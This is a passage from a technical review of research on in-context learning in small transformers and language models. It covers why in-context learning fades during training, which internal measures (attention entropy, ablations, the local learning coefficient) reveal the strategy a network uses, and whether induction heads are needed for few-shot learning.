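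The effect of width suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the network. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data where only one of the strategies would work. Width consistently helped with memorising but not with learning in context. A wider network therefore probably keeps its in-context learning longer because the strategies interfere less with each other, not because it is better at using the context.

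The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. At moderate strengths, in-context learning no longer declined within the run, and what little in-weights learning there was began to fade instead. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights. When they penalised only the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. Penalising only the multi-layer perceptrons or the part that processes the images helped, which fits earlier evidence that perceptrons store much of what a network memorises. However, the regularised networks memorised little or nothing, and a penalty above 0.0001 brought the decline back.

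### A race between two learners

It is not obvious why in-context learning should emerge in a network that can memorise its whole training set. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, attribute it to learning speed. Their network has one attention layer followed by a perceptron. It trains on K items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1, and sees 100 labelled items before each query, including the queried item. The network only memorised the labels when K was far below about 10,000, and only learned in context when K was far above that.

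Nguyen and Reddy trained the perceptron separately and found that it was on course to memorise as many as 50,000 labels. So it had room for the 10,000 labels but hadn't yet stored them when in-context learning emerged.

They capture this in a simplified model. The perceptron memorises, the attention head uses the context, and the network adds up their outputs. Two numbers describe the head: β, how sharply it picks out the matching item, and w, how strongly it passes on that item's label. They grow at the rates

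dw/dt = (c₁/N)·(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β,

where N is the number of items in the context and c₂ lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c₁, the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls as the perceptron memorises. Both rates contain c₁, so the head learns more and more slowly as the perceptron improves. If the perceptron finishes first, c₁ reaches zero and the head stops learning, because no errors are left to correct.

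Without a competing perceptron, the head would need a time of about N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. The time available before the perceptron has memorised everything grows as K^0.7, an exponent that Nguyen and Reddy measured rather than derived. In-context learning emerges if the time needed is shorter than the time available. The threshold K* at which the two times are equal therefore grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 when they trained the original network with contexts of different lengths.

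The time needed also depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in the random starting weights can decide whether a network learns in context. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items, close to the threshold, and most either learned in context fairly early or never did. Musat and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in attention-only networks that could form several in-context circuits. The starting weights determine which circuit dominates, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

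These predictions make the speed account convincing for this network. Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other networks. Whether it does affects how to explain why larger networks need more tasks in the regression experiments.

Their explanation of the fading is less complete. Once the head solves the task, few errors remain for the perceptron to learn from, and memorising slows by a factor of e^(−w). At w = 5, it is about 150 times slower, but it continues. Without regularisation, w also keeps growing and in-context learning lasts. With a penalty λw²/2 on the head, w settles where

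w·e^w = c₃/λ,

and c₃ measures how much the perceptron still has to memorise. For λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ = 1 but only 0.09 when c₃ = 0.0001. The head fades because its contribution is no longer worth the penalty.

Regularisation causes the fading here, whereas it prevented the fading in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The results are compatible to some extent, because the outcome depends on which part of the network is penalised. Nguyen and Reddy had to penalise the attention head more heavily than the perceptron to get this result. But Singh and colleagues also saw in-context learning fade with no regularisation at all, which the simplified model doesn't predict.

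### Whichever strategy predicts better

The fading would make sense without any penalty if memorised answers eventually became more accurate than answers from the context. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a different group from the one behind the 2022 experiments, build a model around this idea. It makes two predictions for an input x and blends them:

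prediction = α(x)·g(x) + (1 − α(x))·h(x).

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query, and the in-context predictor h uses only the labels in the context. The gate α(x) lies between 0 and 1 and learns to give more weight to whichever predictor has had the lower loss on that kind of input.

The in-weights predictor improves each time the input appears. With C possible labels, its avoidable loss after n appearances is about (C − 1)/2 · ln(n)/n. For ten labels, that is 0.21 nats after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor doesn't improve this way, because an attention head with limited sharpness always puts some weight on the wrong examples. If four of eight examples have the wrong label, the paper's formula gives a loss of at least 0.13 nats for the sharpness used in its illustration. The model should therefore rely on the context at first and switch to memory somewhere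 between 100 and 1,000 appearances. Singh and colleagues had also suspected in 2023 that imprecise attention made in-context learning the worse strategy in the long run.

Noise in the labels can favour either copying a label from the context or recalling a memorised one. Suppose each label is wrong 10% of the time. If errors in the context label and the query's label are independent, copying fails 18% of the time and a memorised label fails only 10% of the time. If the two labels are always wrong together, copying never fails, while a memorised label still fails 10% of the time.

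The experiments mostly agree with the model. In one, 20 Omniglot characters made up 90% of the queries and 1,603 rare characters made up the rest. The transformer never learned in context for the common characters, and did so for the rare ones at first but later stopped. Each rare character had appeared about 200 times by the end of training, which the common ones reached within the first 200 steps or so. With artificial items, enough noise in the inputs made memorising so unreliable that in-context learning lasted. A small recurrent network showed the same general pattern, so the failure of recurrent networks in 2022 may have had more to do with the longer sequences than with their design. In another experiment, fine-tuning a small language model on a few facts could make it ignore contrary statements in its prompt.

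One result contradicts the model. With very noisy Omniglot images, the in-weights predictor never became the more accurate one, but the transformer still stopped learning in context. The model also doesn't clearly predict what happens when both strategies can be perfect, the case Singh and colleagues studied. In the group's own experiments on this case, in-context learning declined but didn't vanish with Omniglot characters, and it didn't decline at all with artificial items, even after millions of steps. In the artificial task, however, the context held a single example identical to the query, so the network only had to copy the one label it saw.

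### What replaces in-context learning

In the two-layer transformer from their 2025 work, Singh and colleagues found that context-constrained in-weights learning takes over, rather than the pure memorising these accounts assume. This mixed strategy takes a character's label from the weights but needs that label to appear somewhere in the context.

In-context learning appeared first, and the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. By the end, the network was right 98.7% of the time when the correct label was in the context next to the wrong character. Without the correct label in the context, it was right only 0.08% of the time, even after a run 16 times as long. Chance was 0.008%, so the network had learned something about answering from its weights alone, but very little.

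Suppose the network is given the sequence X 24, Y 25, X, where 24 is the label of X throughout training. While in-context learning dominates, the network uses the usual induction circuit. First-layer heads mark 24 as following an X, and second-layer heads at the final X find the marked label and copy it.

After the switch, the first-layer heads at 24 attend to 24 itself instead of the token before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads mark 24 with the character it belonged to in training, but couldn't verify this directly. The second-layer heads still look for a label marked with X and copy it.

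Swapping weights between checkpoints showed that the change was in the first layer. Singh and colleagues gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, and after the initial jump in performance, this barely changed the networks' behaviour. When they kept the first layer from a given checkpoint and let the rest continue to develop, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the induction heads in the second layer remain after in-context learning disappears, and are then used in a different strategy.

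### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

The shared second layer may also explain why in-context learning emerges at all when another strategy eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with new random labels each time, so that only in-context learning could work, and its progress stalled for a long time. When they repeated the training with the second layer fixed to its final state from an ordinary run, in which the mixed strategy had replaced in-context learning, the network learned quickly. This suggests that in-context learning emerges more easily when the mixed strategy also works, because the two share that layer.

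That second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, so it might have retained something useful. Singh and colleagues therefore took second layers from a network whose training data allowed only the mixed strategy. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible. Earlier and later ones didn't, the later ones probably because they had become too specialised.

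Whether the mixed strategy helps in-context learning emerge depends on how far the mixed strategy has developed. After a switch from the mixed-strategy data to ordinary bursty data, in-context learning appeared briefly in networks whose mixed strategy was still developing, but never in networks where that strategy had fully formed. This could explain why in-context learning never appears on data that are easy to memorise.

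Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a toy model with the loss

(E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·‖a‖²·‖d‖².

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which needs three parts a, b and c to be right. E₂ is the error of the mixed strategy, which needs d, b and c. The shared parts b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d, the two competing uses of the first layer. In the simulations, d has 160 components and a only 20, so the mixed strategy is slower to learn. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, because the first factor is still μ when E₁ = 0. In-context learning forms first whether μ is 0.1 or 0, but it fades as d develops only when μ = 0.1.

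Singh and colleagues designed the model to fit what they had seen, so the fact that in-context learning fades in it is weak evidence for their explanation. But they also used the model to derive a remedy, which is to make in-context learning as accurate as the competing strategy. Normally, the example in the context and the query are different drawings of the same character, so matching them is harder than matching a character to a fixed label. They therefore used the same drawing for both, while keeping 20 drawings per character overall. In-context learning then lasted in the two-layer network. In the 12-layer network from 2023, it showed no sign of declining, although the comparison run without matched drawings hadn't fully lost it over the same period either.

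This may also explain why in-context learning lasted in the artificial task where the example was identical to the query. And it makes the suspicion about imprecise attention more plausible, since an exact match is the easiest for an attention head to find.

A remedy for the loss of in-context learning matters only if the network can also solve the task without using the context. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every training sequence has its own rule for assigning labels, for a total of about 410 million rules in 200,000 steps. A network can't store that many, so no other strategy can replace in-context learning, and studying transience requires a separate set-up.

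### Fading without rival circuits

In-context learning can fade without competition between circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows this with kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted combination of fixed features and can't form new circuits. The paper uses the linear regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues, where memorising the training tasks is the ideal solution when there are a limited number of them.

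As the amount of training data grows, kernel regression learns this memorising solution piece by piece, from simple terms to complicated ones:

1. It learns the average of the training tasks and predicts from that.
2. It learns to multiply each example's input by its answer and add up the results, which gives a rough estimate of the task's coefficients. This works for any task, including new ones.
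3. It learns finer details of how the training tasks are distributed, which pull its estimate towards the tasks it has stored.

On this account, a network that learns new tasks in context has not finished memorising the old ones. In the second stage, its estimate recovers on average only a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, where L is the number of examples and d is the number of coefficients. That fraction is 64% with 16 examples and 8 coefficients, and 96% with 96 examples and 3 coefficients.

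The third stage depends on how the training tasks differ from a normal distribution, such as by being lopsided or having unusually heavy tails. A small random sample of tasks always has some of these irregularities, and a larger sample has fewer. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters mainly because it affects how close the tasks come to a normal distribution. To show this, they chose four tasks with three coefficients each, with an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. A simple network with fixed features learned from these four tasks to handle new ones, and it hadn't begun to memorise the original four after a billion samples.

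Turnbull and Simon tested the same idea on 12-layer transformers, which can form circuits, training each on 256 tasks. With an ordinary random sample of tasks, the transformer first approached the generalising solution and then began to memorise. When they reduced the irregularity in the tails to 30% of its usual size, memorising began later. When they removed it, the transformer didn't memorise at all during the run. The number of tasks alone can't explain these differences, because it was always 256.

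The theory covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon don't claim to have shown that it holds for other tasks. The theory doesn't refute the circuit account of the Omniglot results, where exchanging layers between checkpoints showed a change in one part of the network. In-context learning can probably fade for more than one reason. In both cases, the strategy that works on new tasks is quicker to learn than the one that fits the training data best.

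### What a single checkpoint can show

If in-context learning rises and then falls, we can't tell from one checkpoint's score which phase the model is in. The training loss doesn't help, because it falls in both phases. Comparing two models after the same number of steps can also mislead. A network trained on 1,600 characters may be past its peak while one trained on 12,800 is still close to it, and we would learn little from the difference in their scores about how well either could do at its best.

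The choice of test also matters. In some shorter runs from 2023, Singh and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the network fixed and compared accuracy on new labels with accuracy on swapped ones. With 12,800 characters, accuracy on the new labels had not declined by the end of the run, but accuracy on the swapped labels was already falling, an earlier sign that the network was shifting from in-context learning to memory. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the swapped labels never reached 50%, although the network did learn in context for a while.

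Singh and colleagues suggest that if in-context learning starts to decline, it may be worth stopping training while the loss is still falling. But when they added perceptrons to the two-layer network in 2025 and trained it on 12,800 characters with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later came back.

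## What attention patterns and other internal measures show during training

In-context learning can rise, fall and come back within one training run, so researchers also look inside the network to see which strategy it is using at a given checkpoint. Attention patterns are the easiest place to start because computing them takes only a few test sequences. A change in these patterns is good evidence that something in the network has changed, but quite different strategies can produce the same pattern, and some networks learn in context without attention.

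### How many tokens a head attends to

The entropy of an attention pattern measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For token i it is

H = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The exponential, e^H, turns this into an effective number of positions. If a head attends evenly to 8 tokens, each weight is 1/8, so H = ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and the effective number is 8. If it puts 0.93 on one token and 0.01 on each of the other seven, H is about 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5.

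That number stays at 1.5 whichever token gets the 0.93, so it doesn't show whether that token is useful. Averaging can also hide differences between sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) averages H over many sequences before taking the exponential. A head that attended evenly to 256 positions in half the sequences and to a single position in the other half would get an effective number of 16, which describes neither case.

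A lower number isn't necessarily better, either. In a sequence of 256 symbols from an alphabet of ten, the current symbol has typically occurred about 25 times. An induction head that averages over the symbols that came right after those occurrences should therefore attend to about 25 positions.

Hoogland and colleagues divide the entropy by its largest possible value, which gives 1 and about 0.19 for the two patterns over 8 tokens. In their regression transformer, some heads narrowed their attention to a fixed relative position, such as the previous answer, regardless of the input. To detect this, the researchers also measure how much a head's pattern varies across inputs. The heads whose attention narrowed most also varied least. Low entropy in such a head doesn't mean that it searches the examples for a match.

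### Four strategies in one small transformer

Gibson and colleagues show how far attention readouts can go in telling strategies apart. They train two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten states. Before training, they draw K chains at random, and every training sequence of up to 256 states comes from one of them, so K is the task diversity. They then compare each network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors:

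- One counts states, like the unigram strategy in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, but smooths the proportions.
- One counts transitions, like the bigram strategy, again with smoothing.
- One identifies the chain from its states. It weights the K stored chains by how well they fit the state counts, and predicts from their stored transition probabilities.
- One identifies the chain from its transitions, which distinguish the chains better than state counts do.

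A predictor that counts transitions works on any chain. Using the transitions to identify the chain requires less context, but works only on chains from the training set. With 128 chains, the identifying predictor gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the counting predictor needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

Every network starts by counting states. If K is small, it then identifies the chain, at first from states and gradually from transitions. If K is large, it switches abruptly to counting transitions. If K is in between, it counts transitions for a while but later identifies the chain instead, and so loses its ability to handle new chains.

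Gibson and colleagues track the effective number of positions in each layer, the first layer's average attention to the previous state, and the share of the second layer's attention that goes to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This last share is similar to the prefix-matching score. With ten states, it would be about 0.1 if attention were spread evenly.

| Strategy | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention |
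|---|---|---|
| Counting states | Spread over the sequence | Not used to identify the strategy |
| Identifying the chain from states | Spread over the sequence | Not used to identify the strategy |
| Counting transitions | On the previous state | On what followed the current state |
| Identifying the chain from transitions | On the previous state | Spread over the sequence |

Attention in the first layer becomes focused both in networks that count transitions and in networks that use transitions to identify a stored chain, so this change alone doesn't show whether a network has learned to handle new chains or has begun to memorise the old ones. The second layer distinguishes these two cases. But counting states and using states to identify a stored chain have the same signature, so Gibson and colleagues need the network's predictions to separate them. Those predictions can also be ambiguous,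 because at large K both strategies give fairly similar probabilities to all ten states.

Attention to the previous state can start growing for a reason that has little to do with the final strategy. Averaged over random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state just before the current one. While the network is still counting states, a small shift of attention towards the previous state therefore improves its predictions directly, although the finished induction circuit doesn't use this direct effect.

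Gibson and colleagues tested this in a simplified network by replacing the second-to-last state with a random draw, which removes the regularity. As their theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts that the switch to counting transitions takes time proportional to N/ln N for sequences of fixed length N, so going from 256 to 1,024 states should make it take about 3.2 times as long. The prediction held with plain gradient descent, but more elaborate optimisers and positional encodings add effects that the theory leaves out.

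### Cutting connections one at a time

Gibson and colleagues test which connections within a network its predictions depend on. They draw the network as a graph with 23 connections, counting the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values separately. They cut one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carries with its average over 512 sequences, and measure how much the predictions change. They then keep the connections with the largest effects, cut all the others at once, and check whether adding or removing a single connection makes a difference.

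These ablations distinguish the two strategies that look alike in the attention readouts. Cutting off the current state hardly changes the prediction when the network counts states, but it affects the prediction when the network identifies the chain from states, a strategy that uses both perceptrons.

In networks that count transitions, the ablations confirm the induction circuit, but they also show that the second-layer head's queries, keys and values all come mainly from the perceptron between the two heads. In the usual account, the second-layer head builds its query directly from the current token and its keys from the output of the first-layer head. The attention pattern would look the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

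Networks that identify the chain from transitions work differently:

1. The first-layer head combines each state with the one before it.
2. The first perceptron turns each pair into a vector.
3. The second-layer head averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
4. The second perceptron combines the average with the current state to predict the next one.

The average is a vector that compactly encodes which chain generated the sequence. When Gibson and colleagues took this vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it into a sequence generated by chain A, the network predicted the next state with chain B's probabilities. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because damaging a network can worsen its predictions for many reasons, but it is hard to see why the network would switch to the correct probabilities for another chain unless the vector identified that chain.

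Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 and 128 chains, the connections they had kept reproduced the network's behaviour poorly, and adding single connections helped only a little. But exchanging the codes still worked in both cases.

### Two thresholds in the number of chains

Gibson and colleagues also use the readouts to estimate the numbers of training chains at which the outcome changes. They count a network as having an induction head if the second-layer readout passes 0.45 at any time in training. By this criterion, the first threshold is about 94 chains. Among 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains, with different starting weights, some formed the induction head early and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

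Two interventions suggest that this threshold comes from a race between in-context learning and memorisation, as Nguyen and Reddy had found in a simpler network. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous state about doubled the threshold. Giving the second perceptron the chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. The first result is especially convincing because slowing one part's learning doesn't change what the network can represent.

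The second threshold is the number of chains above which a network that has learned to count transitions never goes on to memorise the chains. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the training loss took to fall below the loss of the ideal transition counter, which requires memorising. The time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and infinite at about 7,000. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that a network memorises, puts the threshold at about 5,000.

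If this is right, a network with enough training tasks never memorises them. Raventós and colleagues disagree with Wurgaft and colleagues on this point. But the threshold is extrapolated from networks that did memorise their tasks. As Gibson and colleagues recognise, no finite run can show that a network trained on more tasks than the threshold will never memorise them.

They do have some evidence of a cause. In a minimal model of the memorising circuit, they replaced both attention heads with fixed operations, one that forms pairs and one that averages. The number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew roughly exponentially with the length of the code vector. This number fell tenfold when they removed a hidden layer from the second perceptron, and hardly changed when they added one to the first. Recovering a chain's transition probabilities from the code therefore seems harder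 than recognising the chain.

### Several circuits on the way to one ability

Attention can also reorganise several times before a network reaches its final strategy. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks that label 64 kinds of item differently. The network sees four labelled items and then a query. The query usually isn't among the four, so the network has to work out which task the examples come from and recall the query's label in that task, rather than just copy a label. This is task identification, because the three tasks are fixed, though the researchers call it meta-learning.

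Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each of them:

- At 30 to 40% accuracy, both layers attended mainly to the query itself. The network ignored the examples and could only guess among the three tasks.
- At about 75%, the first layer attended to the labels in the context, while the second still attended to the query.
- At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second attended to the labels, which by then carried information about the whole pair.

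In the middle stage, the network uses the labels in the context without matching them to their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler case of two tasks in which every item has its own label. Suppose item X has label 5 in one task and label 9 in the other. If another item in the context has label 5, X can't have it, so the answer must be 9. With K kinds of item and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the network picks one of the two labels at random. Its accuracy is then ½ + 2/(K − 1), which is 79% for 8 kinds of item, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. The accuracy of networks that could only use this circuit closely matched these predictions.

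The formula also explains why the middle stage disappeared in runs with 128 or more kinds of item, where the labels alone would add less than two points. Noisier items, and items with very unequal frequencies, could also make a network skip one or both early stages. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such items are hard to memorise, since the early circuits rely on stored labels.

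The network attends to the labels in both of the later stages, but it uses the pairing of items with labels only in the last. Accuracy with shuffled labels rose when the middle circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why language models do well with random labels in Min and colleagues' experiments. That is possible, but recognising the task from the input text would also explain those results.

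With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in steps. The attention measures still changed abruptly, and a pattern like that of the middle stage appeared in one head at around step 30,000. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes inside the network.

Minegishi and colleagues also measured attention in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on film reviews with two labelled examples. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels mostly in later ones, the same order as in the small network's final circuit. But they averaged over all the heads in each layer of a finished model, so the comparison doesn't show how the pattern formed or whether the predictions depend on it.

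### A measure that needs no circuit in advance

Researchers need some idea of what an attention head might do before they can track it. They can measure the local learning coefficient without such a hypothesis, because it depends only on the loss near the current weights. The coefficient measures how degenerate the loss surface is there, meaning how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss.

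Hoogland and colleagues define it by the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant.

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, so V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A network with d weights that all behave like the w² example has λ = d/2, and redundancy among the weights lowers this. So 2λ is roughly the number of weights that matter, and a lower λ means a simpler solution. For real networks, researchers estimate λ by taking random steps in the weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

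Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run at the points where the curve of λ levelled off, and then looked for changes within each stage:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
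| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the token-loss difference rose |

The same four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds. A fifth stage followed, but Hoogland and colleagues found no clear change that accompanied it.

Hoogland and colleagues report that, during the second stage, the later heads of the induction circuit began to read from what the earlier heads wrote before there was any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Attention can therefore be a late sign that a circuit is forming.

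In their regression transformer, λ fell for much of the run after in-context learning had appeared. Over the same period, many of the weights that rescale the network's internal vectors shrank to zero, which may account for part of the fall. The network also became worse at learning from examples with unusually large inputs, but this was not visible in the loss on typical sequences, which kept improving.

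The evidence has limits. In theory, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable anyway, but nobody has fully explained why. The position of the stage boundaries also depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve. Although the paper's title states that degeneracy drives development, Hoogland and colleagues show only that the two change together, and they leave the causal question to future work.

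Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use λ to explain why in-context learning can be transient. They trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks. With 16 to 128 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression, which works on new tasks, and then began memorising its training tasks. With 362 or more tasks, it stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training.

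They borrow an explanation from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n samples is the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple solution can be ahead early on and a more accurate one later. Suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a λ 20 higher. Ridge regression is ahead until about 20,000 samples. If extra tasks halve the loss advantage of memorising to 0.005, ridge regression stays ahead until about 43,000. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the same kind of trade-off with a different measure of complexity.

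In their main test, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ only in fully trained networks, so they compared the two solutions rather than following one network from the first to the second. As they expected, the memorising networks' λ rose as the number of tasks grew, and it overtook ridge regression's roughly where transience began. Unexpectedly, it then stopped rising at 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks memorised incompletely.

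Their explanation also implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, but above a certain number of tasks it wasn't. The reasons they consider include limited capacity and too little training. The second threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimate is what a capacity limit would produce, although they found it with Markov chains, not regression.

### Attention without in-context learning, and the reverse

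Focused attention also forms when there is nothing to learn from the examples, so a head that attends to them does not by itself show that the network is learning from them. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of decreasing importance. The rule was the same in every sequence, so the network could store it in its weights and had no new task to infer.

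Focused attention still formed in stages. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each group had its own head. Someone tracking only attention entropy would probably see step-like drops, much as in a network that is learning to learn in context. Yüksel and colleagues found fewer stages when there was too little training data, so the number of stages depends on the amount of data as well as the task.

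An attention pattern can also persist after the network stops using the strategy it was part of. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer networks, second-layer heads still found and copied a label after in-context learning had faded, but first-layer heads had changed what marked that label. The circuit would have seemed intact to someone looking only at the second layer.

A lack of focused attention also doesn't establish that a model lacks in-context learning. The minimal model of Gibson and colleagues has no learned attention, only a fixed average over pairs of neighbouring states. With enough chains and a code vector of about 100 numbers or more, which is enough to hold all the transition probabilities between ten states, it came close to ideal transition counting on chains that were not in its training data. When the researchers forced the second layer of a full transformer to attend evenly,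 the transformer still went through all four phases, provided its vectors were about 100 numbers long. In such a network, the induction readout would stay at its baseline throughout training.

In-context learning doesn't need attention. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues' recurrent networks learned new functions from examples. Tong and Pehlevan (2024) report in-context learning in multi-layer perceptrons, and Floyd, Rios and colleagues (2026) extend this beyond neural networks in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*. So even if induction heads turn out to explain most in-context learning in transformers, the definition of in-context learning can't include them.

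### Combining the measures

Only a behavioural test, such as one that uses new tasks or reassigned labels, can establish that a network learns in context. Internal measures help explain how it does so and when the mechanism formed, but each leaves something different unexplained.

| Measure | What it supports alone | What it needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | A head narrowed or widened its attention at a certain time | Which tokens it attends to, and whether the choice varies with the input |
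| Attention to the previous token | Information about neighbouring tokens is available to later layers | A readout from the later layers, and a test on new tasks |
| Prefix-matching score | A head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of a token | The head's effect on the output |
| Ablation of a connection | The predictions depend on that connection for the inputs tested | Joint ablations, in case other parts do the same job |
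| Exchanging vectors between sequences | The vector determines which task the network performs | A test of whether the network can form such a vector for a new task |
| Local learning coefficient | The loss surface near the weights has changed | A behavioural or circuit measure to identify the change |

Attention readouts take little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, while tracing a circuit takes many more runs of the network. Researchers can reasonably compute the readouts throughout training and save the ablations for the checkpoints around each jump. Some of those checkpoints should come from well before the jump, because in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the parts of the induction circuit had begun to connect before their attention patterns changed.

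## Whether induction heads are needed for few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues tied induction heads mainly to the drop in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text. Whether few-shot learning needs them is a separate question, and it could need them in two senses. A finished model might rely on its induction heads whenever it learns from examples. Or training might have to produce induction heads before few-shot learning can develop, even if the finished model hardly uses them. Researchers test the first claim by ablating heads in trained models, and the second by changing the training. So far, induction heads look important when the answer is in the prompt, and much less important when the model has to come up with the answer itself.

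### Removing heads from finished models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary text (mean ablation). As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

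Their main tasks used abstract patterns and meaningless labels. In one, the model had to answer "Foo" if four letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating 1% of the heads lowered this to 59.7%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. With 3% ablated, accuracy was 51.5%, close to chance.

The effect extended beyond repeated letters. In another task, the model had to tell fruit-animal pairs such as "grape shark" from furniture-profession pairs such as "couch soldier". Ablating 3% of the heads lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 98.3%. On ordinary language tasks, ablation brought few-shot accuracy close to zero-shot accuracy.

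Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the alternating letters, blocking this attention in 1% of the heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, almost as far as ablating those heads did. The heads could still do everything else, so the matching itself seems to matter for this task.

Two later studies found similar effects on other tasks. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact copies, then asked them to copy a new list. Ablating induction heads hurt performance more than ablating random heads in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

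Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested models on sequences in which the same token had different successors in different contexts. This also happens in natural text. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a model must use the context to predict which name follows the next "San". Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right context. When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. So induction heads can do more than repeat the last continuation. But in both studies, the right answer was a token already in the prompt.

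### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a compact code for a task, which researchers can extract from a model's attention heads. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), inserting the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even if its prompt contains no examples of them. Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that carry such codes with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They calculated a function-vector score for each head:

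1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by ā.
4. Subtract the two probabilities of the correct answer:

score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head output = ā) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

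Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt ends with "big", and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.04. If inserting ā for one head raises this to 0.07, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. Its final score is the average over many prompts and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the effect of removing them on 19 others, so they didn't choose heads using the test tasks.

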